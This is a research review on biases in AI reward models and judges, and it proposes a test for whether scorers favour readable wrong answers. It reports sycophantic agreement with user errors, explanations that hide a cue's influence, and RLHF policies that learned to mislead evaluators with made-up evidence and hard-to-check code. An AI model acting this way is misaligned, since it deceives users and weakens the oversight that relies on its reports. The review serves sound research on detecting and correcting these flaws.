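The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred an answer that agreed with the user's mistake to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the answer that agreed, but on the hardest questions it chose agreement 45% of the time. The unexplained correction may have lost partly because it gave no reasons, so the 95% figure doesn't measure a preference for agreement alone.

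Crowdworkers without internet access also compared the explained corrections with the agreeing answers. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no position of their own to defend. Some may have found the wrong answer convincing.

Sharma and colleagues prompted a model to write sycophantic answers and used the reward model to pick the best of 4,096 samples. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A scorer that always ranked truthful answers above sycophantic ones would have reduced this to about 25%, so the samples often included a truthful answer that the reward model scored below a sycophantic one.

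Newer evidence suggests that people don't have a strong general preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to grade how much the answers in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. People preferred the more agreeable answer in a larger share of pairs than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworker judgments from Anthropic, 8.6 points in Arena votes and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment.

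Much of this preference concerned valid claims, where agreeing is right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena voters still favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favored the less agreeable one. Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy will be stronger when the person who asked also rates the answers, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will think the agreeing answer is true. Arena voters do rate answers to their own questions, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to confirm the idea.

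Reward models still sometimes score answers that agree with a user's mistake above answers that correct it. Shapira and colleagues used questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

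Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available. They kept only questions on which a reward model scored the correct option highest when the user suggested no answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored it between 24% and 63% of the time. An inability to check doesn't explain this result, because the models could identify the correct answer without the suggestion.

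### How scorers treat doubt

Fein and colleagues also compared direct answers ("The answer is 12") with hedged ones ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12"). A good reward model should rank a direct correct answer highest and a direct wrong answer lowest, with the hedged versions in between. But hedging the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across four sets of multiple-choice questions.

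A correct answer could therefore score lower than a wrong one because it was hedged. On school arithmetic, Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the strongest reward models in the test, scored the hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The answers showed no working, so the reward models had little to base a score on except the wording and what they had learned in training.

When both answers to an arithmetic question were wrong, the four newer reward models scored the hedged one higher at most 5.6% of the time, even though hedging was appropriate. They did so more often on some other questions, and one of them scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time on a general-knowledge test. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy on these scores, but a policy rewarded this way on arithmetic would score higher by dropping the hedge, whether or not its answer was correct.

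Hedging also affects how people judge scientific claims. In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 432 people and two language models rated several wordings of research findings, such as the finding that statins reduce the risk of major cardiovascular events. Adding "might" or "the study suggests that" lowered credibility ratings by 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Using the past tense, which also limits the claim, raised them by 0.05 points.

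Readers may accept caution but object to hedges that tell them little. When Peters and colleagues asked which wording would best report a finding about a treatment, 64% of people chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". Many thought "might" was too vague. Only 6% chose the flat statement "XYZ is an effective treatment".

ChatGPT-5 chose the flat statement 52% of the time, in one case because it was "easiest for non-expert audiences to interpret and use". DeepSeek-V3.1 chose "This study suggests" 56% of the time, so not all language models prefer the flat statement. But both models rated flat statements as more credible than lay readers did, while psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them as less credible. An LLM judge with ChatGPT-5's preference would encourage false simplicity. The study collected the models' opinions but did not use the models to grade or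 train another model.

### Explanations that hide the real reason

An answer can also misrepresent how the model reached it. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was B. They kept the cases where the cue changed a model's answer, then sampled repeatedly to get pairs of explanations for the same answer, one acknowledging the cue's influence and one omitting it.

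One question was which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. The correct answer is Mississippian, but the professor supposedly chose Hohokam. Both responses gave Hohokam as the answer. The honest one acknowledged that Mississippian seemed to fit best and gave deference to the professor as its reason. The other gave a made-up reason, that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders.

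GPT-4o rated each explanation separately from 0 to 10 and was told to give higher ratings to answers that followed the user's instructions. Excluding ties, the concealing explanation got the higher rating 63% to 71% of the time, depending on which model wrote the pair.

This doesn't show that GPT-4o favored concealment for its own sake. It had no information that the cue had changed the answer, so it may have scored the admission as a sign of confusion. Some prompts instructed the model not to be influenced by the cue, which would justify a lower rating for admitting its influence, but the preference also appeared for cues without that instruction. Explanations that concealed the cue's influence were also often shorter, and always choosing the shorter explanation would have favored concealment 69–82% of the time.

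Chua and Evans did not train a policy, and they call their evidence indirect because they had no access to the reward models that companies use. They found that DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. R1's training mainly rewarded correct final answers, which would have left little incentive to write explanations that look good. But R1 also writes much longer reasoning, so the difference may have other causes.

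### What a simple correction can remove

Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases from reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the score from it. They averaged these lists for hedged answers and for direct ones, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, d, that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from every answer:

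h_new = h − (d · h)d

If h is (3, 4) and the hedging direction d is (0, 1), the corrected list is (3, 0). The score can no longer depend on the part of h along d. The same method was used for other biases.

| Bias | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for hedging a correct answer | 9.4 to 30.6 points of accuracy | −3.6 to 1.8 points |
| Penalty for padding a correct answer (four newer models) | 7.5 to 25.0 points | 3.0 to 6.4 points |
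| Preference for options in certain positions | Present in all five models | Smaller in some models |
| Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion | 24% to 63% of cases | No reduction without other losses |
| Preference for or against particular models' writing styles | Weak but present in all five models | Too complex for this method |

The penalty for padding is the opposite of the usual length bias. Developers of the newer reward models tried to prevent a preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. Padding deserves a lower score, but these reward models sometimes preferred a shorter wrong answer to a padded correct one. A policy trained on such scores could learn to oversimplify its answers.

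After the hedging correction, the reward models also scored hedging more sensibly, favoring direct answers more often when they could identify the correct one. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged one 65.4% of the time when it could identify that answer and 33.7% of the time when it could not. Before the correction, both figures were about 99%.

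The corrections had little effect on general accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1% after the hedging correction and fell to 69.3% when Fein and colleagues combined the corrections. Their statistical test ruled out only a loss of more than 5 points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

Agreement was harder to remove because agreeing with a user is often right. Reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other problems. Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreeing answers by β × log(m₁/m₀), but only when the user is mistaken. This penalty would be just large enough to keep training from increasing sycophancy. They haven't tested it, and it requires a detector that can recognize both the user's mistake and subtle agreement with it.

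### Approval without correctness

A scorer's preferences affect users only if training or selection passes them on. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people judge a policy's answers from before and after training. The policy answered questions about long passages and wrote programs, and evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

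For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried a general reward model trained on Arena votes and one trained on judgments of similar arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The last column covers questions the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
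|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of more answers after training, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. On the reading task, the evidence the policy made up, including statistics, was more convincing after training. Before training, it had sometimes been irrelevant or nonsensical.

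Technical complexity can hide errors in programs. Programs written after training had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators found them harder to follow and relied on running tests. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The version from before training passed 58.3%, and its error was easy to find because the code was clearly organized.

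Other researchers later examined the published code for the reading task and found that the policy received only the first 482 tokens of each passage during training, although the passages averaged about 5,000. It therefore usually lacked the text needed to determine the correct answer. The reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the passage, so they couldn't check the answer against it. When the researchers reran the original training, the policy learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

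The critics then repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages and a newer policy that reasoned before answering. Correctness rose along with the reward. When they cut the passages again, correctness fell, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling correctness did not return. The newer policy or its reasoning must therefore explain part of the difference. The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming policy.

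Wen and colleagues replied that people with limited time can't check a long article either, so withholding the passage from the reward model imitates realistic supervision. They added that training software commonly cuts long texts short, although the paper had not mentioned these limits.

The human measurements are still valid, because the evaluators had the passages and accepted more wrong answers from the trained policies. But the reading task no longer shows that ordinary training makes models misleading, since most developers would give the policy and the reward model the passages. It shows that training can make arguments more persuasive even when neither the policy nor the reward model has the information needed to find the correct answer. A scorer with all the material can be in a similar position on a hard question if it can't work out which answer is right.

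The programming result seems stronger. The code cut off only about 30% of the problem descriptions, and a reward based on a few easy tests is a realistic weakness. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on actual correctness, the policies became more accurate and evaluators accepted their wrong answers far less often, which suggests that the weak rewards caused much of the problem.

### Other changes in trained policies

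*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that vague and empty language also increased after RLHF, while evaluators became more satisfied. Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim, and paltering is using true statements to mislead. The table shows how much each kind of language rose on three sets of questions.

| Kind of language | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
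| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

The increases were much smaller outside Marketplace, so its figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere. The comparison shows that the trained policy changed, but not which property of the reward caused each change.

The evidence on whether reward models encourage agreement with users is mixed. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, a policy trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than its starting model. Best-of-n selection increased sycophancy on questions where the reward model favored agreement and reduced it on the others. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy, including repeating a user's mistake, rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But the model was already sycophantic before that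 stage, so earlier training must also have contributed.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues isolated the effect of a judge's instructions. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor agreement. Claude Opus then wrote two grading rubrics for each value, one emphasizing it and one emphasizing its opposite. Nobody mentioned sycophancy to Claude, but in the social harmony rubric it told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

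A separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter policy was trained with each rubric. After 1,000 steps, the policies trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The gap between the paired rubrics grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 at the end of training, when it was still growing.

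Bhattacharjee and colleagues had selected these values to produce an effect, and of 20 randomly chosen values, some raised agreement and others lowered it. They also produced a larger increase without any training, by placing a short description of the user just before the question. This raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 finished models.

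## How to test a scorer for the bias

None of the studies of jargon, familiar wording and hard questions compared correct answers that are hard to read with wrong answers that are easy to read. A developer can run this comparison with a few hundred questions and some expert help. The test also needs to compare correct answers that are easy to read with wrong answers that are hard to read, because a scorer that often picks easy-to-read wrong answers may just be bad at recognizing correct ones.

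Existing votes can't replace such a test because formatting, length and vocabulary vary with the question's difficulty and the answer's correctness, as *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French site Compar:IA, points out.

### Four answers to each question

Here are four answers to "Why is it warmer in London in July than in January?"

| | Accessible | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "The Earth's axis is tilted, so in July the Sun climbs higher over London and the days there last longer." | "Axial obliquity gives London a smaller solar zenith angle at noon and a longer photoperiod in July than in January." |
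| Wrong | "The Earth's orbit is oval, so in July the planet comes closer to the Sun and London gets extra heat." | "Orbital eccentricity gives London a shorter heliocentric distance and a higher solar flux at noon in July than in January." |

All four answers have 20 words, and the two wrong ones make the same mistake. The accessible answers have 27 syllables each and the dense ones have 39, so by that measure the mistake doesn't affect readability. Long words often take more tokens, though, so the dense answers may still be longer for a reward model. The tester should match token counts where possible and otherwise include length in the analysis.

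A language model can produce all four answers by writing a dense version and an accessible version of a neutral correct draft and of a neutral wrong draft, as in the jargon tests. Experts then confirm which answers are correct and check that the two versions of each draft make the same claims with the same confidence.

Using a language model for that check is cheaper but riskier. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* used Gemini 2.5 Pro to review rewritten pairs and kept only those where the model's judgment matched the original human preference. This left between 291 and 397 of every 500 pairs. Such a filter can remove the pairs that are hard for language models to judge, which matter most here.

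A test of an LLM judge should present every pair of answers in both orders. In one experiment, when the better answer moved from first place to second, Qwen3-8B reversed 45.8% of its correct choices and DeepSeek-R1 reversed 7.9%. A standard reward model scores each answer alone, so order doesn't affect its scores.

The tester also needs to know which questions the scorer can answer unaided. An LLM judge could try each question eight times without seeing any of the four answers. Questions it gets right at least seven times go in one group, and those it gets right at most once go in another. A standard reward model can't answer questions, but the tester can measure how well it separates correct answers from wrong ones in the same style. This check should use a different wrong answer from the main test, so that one lucky score doesn't affect both.

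Any scorer should also pass a basic competence check, such as preferring an answer to a scrambled copy of it.

### The main comparison and its mirror image

The main comparison is between the dense correct answer and the accessible wrong one. The reverse comparison is between the accessible correct answer and the dense wrong one. The table shows three invented sets of results.

| Dense correct beats accessible wrong | Accessible correct beats dense wrong | Likely explanation |
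|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | The scorer is weak at checking but favors neither style. |
| 43% | 79% | The scorer favors accessible answers. |
| 79% | 43% | The scorer favors dense answers. |

Another check is to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one written in the same style. If a scorer picks the correct answer in 80% of accessible pairs but only 55% of dense ones, it probably can't judge the correctness of dense answers well, which is a different problem from giving lower scores to dense writing.

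A judge's stated reasons cannot replace these comparisons. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to list criteria, compare the answers on each one, then choose a winner. When they rewarded the judge mainly for choosing the right winner, its accuracy on winners rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but its accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. They suspect that such judges choose a winner first, then fit the reasons to it.

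### The exchange rate

A logistic model can combine all the comparisons:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(b + w₁c + w₂a + w₃ck + w₄ak)

Here A is the answer shown first and B the other one. The terms are:

- c is +1 if only A is correct, −1 if only B is correct, and 0 otherwise.
- a is +1 if only A is accessible, −1 if only B is accessible, and 0 otherwise.
- k is 1 if the scorer can answer the question unaided and 0 if it can't.
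- b is the advantage of being shown first.

The weight on correctness is w₁ for questions the scorer can't answer and w₁ + w₃ for questions it can. The weight on accessibility is w₂ for the first group and w₂ + w₄ for the second. There is no separate term for k because k is the same for both answers.

The exchange rate is the accessibility weight divided by the correctness weight. If the correctness weight is positive, an exchange rate above 1 means an accessible wrong answer usually beats a dense correct one. A rate between 0 and 1 means the scorer favors accessibility but still usually picks the correct answer. A negative rate means the scorer favors dense answers.

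The table uses invented weights and leaves out the effect of display order.

| Questions | Correctness weight | Accessibility weight | Exchange rate | Dense correct beats accessible wrong | Accessible correct beats dense wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer can't answer | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 43% | 79% |
| Scorer can answer | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 85% | 96% |

This scorer gives accessibility the same weight in both groups, so w₄ is zero. A negative w₄ would mean the scorer gave accessibility more weight when it couldn't answer.

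The exchange rate can mislead when both weights are tiny. Weights of 0.05 for correctness and 0.10 for accessibility give a rate of 2, but the dense correct answer would still win 49% of the time. The tester should therefore report the weights as well.

With a reward model, the tester can compare scores directly. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics. A correct answer scored 4.48, and a copy with one crucial word wrong scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66, so the extra length changed the score by 0.19, 19 times as much as correctness did. Liu, Yao and colleagues chose this single example to illustrate the problem.

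### How many questions the test needs

Suppose a scorer prefers the accessible wrong answer 60% of the time. To tell this apart from an even split, the tester needs about

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194 pairs

The 1.96 sets the total risk of a false alarm in either direction at 5%. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a true 60% preference, at 80%. Detecting a 70% preference takes about 47 pairs, while detecting a 55% preference takes about 780.

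The pairs must be independent, so each should come from a different question, and a pair shown in both orders still counts as one. The test needs 194 pairs from questions the scorer can answer and another 194 from questions it can't. Even 194 pairs give only a rough estimate. If the accessible answer wins 116 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 53% to 66%.

The main comparison and its mirror image use the same questions, so the tester can compare them with McNemar's test, which counts only questions where the two results differ. Suppose that on 50 questions the scorer picks the correct answer only in the mirror image, and on 25 it does so only in the main comparison. The test statistic is (|50 − 25| − 1)² / (50 + 25), or about 7.7, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

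The logistic model uses several pairs from each question, so its margins of error must allow for their similarity. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026), a study of manipulative prompts, does this by treating all results from one question as a cluster.

It also helps to fix the analysis in advance and include trivial scorers for comparison. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did both, and its trivial scorers were random choice and a rule that used only length. If a length rule does well on the four-answer test, the tester hasn't matched the lengths properly.

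### What RM-Bench measures

RM-Bench is the existing test most like the four-answer design. It has 1,327 questions on chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each question has a correct answer and a wrong answer, both written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. For safety questions, "correct" means refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

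Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine pairs per question. The Easy score covers pairs in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and the Hard score covers pairs in which the wrong answer does. In the Normal pairs, both have the same style.

The table includes results from Liu and colleagues, from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), and from Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*.

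| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Approximate exchange rate for elaborate style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 1.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B with ordinary training (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 1.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B with reweighted training (2026) | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.6 |

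The last column is a rough calculation from the Easy and Hard scores, converted to log-odds, the scale on which the weights in the logistic model add up. Half the sum of the two log-odds is the correctness weight, and half their difference is the style weight. This correctness weight predicts the Normal score to within 4 points in all four rows.

This bias has largely disappeared from the best reward models, but ordinary preference data can still produce it. Wang and colleagues reduced it by estimating how each training pair affected the RM-Bench scores, then changing the pairs' weights and retraining. The Hard score rose by 14.2 points and the Easy score fell by 14.0, so the change barely showed in the overall average. They used RM-Bench itself to choose the weights, so the gains may not fully carry over to other tests.

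RM-Bench varies the formatting and length of answers but doesn't test dense language. Its short correct chat answers average 40 tokens, and the detailed plain-text ones average 351. It also doesn't sort questions by whether the scorer can answer them, though results by subject are a partial substitute. The 2024 Skywork model scored 28.4% on Hard pairs in mathematics and 30.7% in code, far below its average.

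### RewardBench 2 and JudgeBiasBench

In RewardBench 2, a scorer must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark from 1,865 questions, about 70% of them from real conversations with chatbots. *CLM-as-a-Judge* lists scores of 87.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model and 73.2% for Qwen3-32B, a general language model acting as a judge.

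The Ties part of RewardBench 2 uses questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Comparing the gap with the spread is similar to measuring the exchange rate. But the correct answers, such as "red" and "green", are equally easy to read. Ties questions that each had both accessible and dense correct answers would be more useful for testing this bias.

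The rest of RewardBench 2 doesn't vary style and correctness separately. Its factual questions may also leave out many hard cases, because Malik and colleagues labeled an answer accurate or inaccurate only if two language models agreed.

JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, covers 12 biases. Its "concreteness" test adds specific details, including numbers and complex terms, to the worse answer and removes them from the better one. The score is the share of originally correct choices that become wrong. It was 45.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 7.9% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 1.4% for Kimi-K2.

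Those results show that some scorers reward technical detail too much. The benchmark can't detect the opposite bias because it never adds technical detail to the better answer. A scorer that always penalized complex terms would look very robust. In addition, the original labels record which answer people preferred, which may not be the correct one.

The scoring rule can also exaggerate a bias, because it doesn't count wrong choices that become correct. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 of its correct choices (10.2%) to wrong ones, but it also changed 291 wrong choices to correct ones. Its accuracy fell by only about 2 points, from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%, so its bias was much more harmful.

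### How to measure accessibility

The tester must also confirm that the accessible answers really are easier to read. Reading formulas are the cheapest way to do this. The Flesch Reading Ease score, for example, is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. The accessible answers about London score 72 and the dense ones score 22. But the formula doesn't measure whether a reader knows the words or whether the text explains them.

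*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The popular Flesch-Kincaid grade level had a correlation of only 0.16 with the ratings, and the best formula reached 0.37. People gave one summary 4.05 out of 5 for reading ease, although most of the formulas put it at college level or above. The summary used the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" but explained that this was a very serious lung disease.

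The five language models that Cachola and colleagues tested did better, and their scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.45 to 0.56. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) also found that LLM ratings were among the best measures on five datasets, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.7 in absolute value.

Readability formulas and language models can show opposite trends in the same texts. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) examines the abstracts of 24,772 NeurIPS papers. Their average Flesch Reading Ease fell from about 24 in 1987 to about 13 in 2024, and the other classical formulas also showed the abstracts getting harder to read. But when six language models rated the abstracts, each using three prompts, the rated readability stayed about the same until 2022 and then rose.

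Rangarajan and Krishnan suggest that language models reward the smooth style of AI-assisted writing and overlook how much harder long words and sentences are to read. That is plausible, but no human readers rated the abstracts, so the readability formulas could be wrong rather than the models. Cachola and colleagues found that these formulas matched human ratings less well than language models did.

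This disagreement is a particular problem for testing an LLM judge. If the model that measures accessibility favors the same answers as the judge, the tester may measure what language models rate highly rather than what people can read. The judges that Cao and colleagues tested also agreed less about which answer was more accessible than about which was more technical.

A comprehension test with the intended readers is the most direct measure of difficulty. Each reader sees one of the four answers and then says, for example, what it gives as the cause of London's warm summers. Readers should report what the answer claims, even if the claim is false. The share of readers who report it correctly and the time they take are both useful measures. The tester can run this test on a sample of the questions, then check whether the formulas or LLM ratings predict the results well enough to use on the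 rest.

### Testing the consequences

A scorer can have a bias that makes little difference in practice. The easiest way to check whether the bias matters is to compare the answers the scorer picks in best-of-n selection with randomly selected ones.

A training experiment takes more compute but is more realistic. The developer trains three copies of the same policy: one with the original scorer, one with a version corrected for its preference for accessible answers, and one with rewards based on reference answers. The developer should repeat each run several times because results vary.

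The tester then measures accuracy, reading level, and the share of wrong answers that express no doubt, using new questions and separating those the scorer can answer from those it can't. If the bias is harmful, the copy trained with the original scorer should write answers that are easier to read but less accurate than the corrected copy's, with the loss of accuracy mainly on questions the scorer can't answer. If its answers are easier to read and just as accurate, the preference is probably helping readers.

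A reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it selects answers better than it predicts how well it trains a policy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the accuracy of its choices. When they trained policies with 17 reward models, those with scores from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good policies, while some with higher scores produced worse ones because they came from a different starting model than the policy.

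Other benchmarks have the same limitation. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. Liu and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.55) between RM-Bench scores and the performance of trained policies, but it could have been due to chance (p = 0.07). They also found, in a comparison of only four reward models, that those with higher Hard scores in chat produced policies that relied less on style.

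### Results for and against each cause

Comparing the four answers can't separate every possible cause. Testing the effects of familiar wording and rare methods requires more versions of the answers, and testing the effect of the reader requires questions that state who is asking.

| Proposed cause | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of dense language | Dense correct answers lose to accessible correct ones of the same length, even on questions the scorer can answer. | Dense correct answers win at least half the time. |
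| Preference for familiar wording | Among equally dense correct answers, those with improbable wording lose to those with stock phrases. | Improbable wording makes no difference once experts confirm equal quality. |
| Inability to check | A reference answer greatly increases the weight on correctness. | The accessible wrong answer wins just as often when the scorer has a reference answer. |
| Expecting the usual method or belief | A plainly written correct answer loses when it uses a rare method or contradicts a common belief. | Such answers do as well as conventional ones that are equally clear and correct. |
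| Length | The preference disappears when token counts match. | The preference stays the same when token counts match. |
| Human raters' preferences | Raters favor the same answers in the same pairs, and relabeling the training data removes the reward model's preference. | Raters show no such preference, but the reward model does. |
| Suiting the answer to the reader | The scorer favors accessible answers for a beginner and dense ones for a specialist. | The scorer favors accessible answers for both. |

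Several causes can affect the same scorer. An inability to check answers would, by itself, push the results of both the main comparison and its mirror image toward 50%. If the dense correct answer wins only 30% of the time and the accessible correct answer wins 70%, the scorer must also favor accessibility or something that goes with it. Giving the scorer a reference answer might then raise the 30% to 80%. That would solve the practical problem for questions that have a reference answer, but the preference could still decide the outcome for questions that don't.
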